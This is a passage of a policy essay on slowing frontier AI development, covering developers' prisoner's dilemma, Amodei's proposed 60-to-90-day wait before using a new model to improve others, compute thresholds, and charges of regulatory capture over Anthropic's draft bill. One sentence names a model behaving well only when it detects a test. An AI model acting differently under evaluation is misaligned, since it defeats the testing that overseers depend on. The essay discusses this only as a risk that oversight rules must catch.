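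Companies face a similar problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each gains more by racing, so both race. A law that slows both would leave each with 3 instead of 1, so selfish companies could sincerely want a law that binds them all.

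### Developers who ask for rules

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). These tools would make a slowdown possible, but the signers did not ask for one.

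In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again called for strict limits on the same day, just after Amodei's second essay.

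Industry requests for regulation are less unusual than they seem. The aviation industry asked for both the useful 1926 law on safety and the self-serving 1938 law on routes and fares.

AI developers' requests for regulation support the capture account more than the others, though capture here could produce rules that are too strict for newcomers. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may just want to block competitors. The main reason to think the requests are sincere is the prisoner's dilemma. How much influence the companies have is also unclear. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials are losing patience with them.

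### Rules that officials can correct

If the first rules could be too strict or too lax, it matters a great deal how easily officials can change them. Romano proposes a sunset clause for financial laws, under which they would expire after five or six years unless renewed. With a new generation of AI models every six months, five years covers ten generations, so an AI law might need a two-year clause. But Congress has struggled to pass one AI law and could easily fail to renew it every two years, in which case useful rules would lapse. Senator Cruz's bill instead puts the expiry date on the exemption from a rule, so the rule would apply again if officials did nothing.

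Thresholds such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations need regular adjustment too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the threshold today would cross it in about twenty months, so the rule would get stricter without anyone changing it, as the old lift rule did.

Raising the threshold fourfold each year would keep the rule aimed at the largest models. But developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a rising threshold could eventually exempt a model as dangerous as those it once covered. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that officials be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its level.

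Scheduled reviews work better for technologies that change slowly than for those that change fast. Leicht doubts that regular reports can keep up, because a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. A review can instead begin when a company does something new, and Amodei proposes a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. This would give officials evidence about the specific model they have to judge, though someone would still have to act on it.

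### Amodei's timed waits

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit, and wider controls on the pace of development. The law would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

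The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build even better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still sell the model during the wait if the other rules allowed it.

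Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day wait and has already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period is easy to correct because it is a single number. It also gives outsiders time to examine a model before developers build on it. In June, Anthropic and the government took 18 days to gather the evidence that ended the export controls, so 60 days would be enough for tests of that kind. But 60 days might not be enough to find a subtle flaw, such as a model behaving well only when it detects a test.

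The wait would delay AI progress less than one might expect, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay the arrival of AI far beyond human ability by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets back dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

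Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. Amodei wrote in September about the benefits of gaining "an extra year or two", and a 60-day wait would be much shorter than that unless an agency extended it.

### Is the plan capture?

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a similar charge against the September version from the opposite political direction. Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. He is especially sceptical of evaluators who work inside a company because, he argues, if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there.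 He notes that bank supervisors can work inside banks only because the government backs them.

A leaked draft bill gave the critics better evidence. In October 2026 Politico published a draft that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have let developers pay their own evaluators and overridden some state laws.

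*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft AI bill was much weaker than a rival bill in the House and might forestall stronger rules later. This risk resembles the tobacco case, in which weak federal law overrode the states. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to change the bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who explained that some ideas about pacing were too new to put into a bill.

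The November essay is stricter on these points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. An essay is less of a commitment than a bill, so the next draft bill Anthropic shows to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants.

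The proposal's parts would also affect competitors differently. Audits and resident evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a small one, so they could protect the leaders. A waiting period could weaken the leader if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, because rivals could catch up during the wait. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up much of a lead. If lobbyists get the wait dropped but leave the audits in place, the charge of regulatory capture will look much stronger.

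Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI down in the near future, whether or not anyone has worked out a careful way to do it. If nobody has, he thinks they will shut down a laboratory or two, or ban new models outright. The June controls, for which officials had to fall back on export law, are a small precedent.
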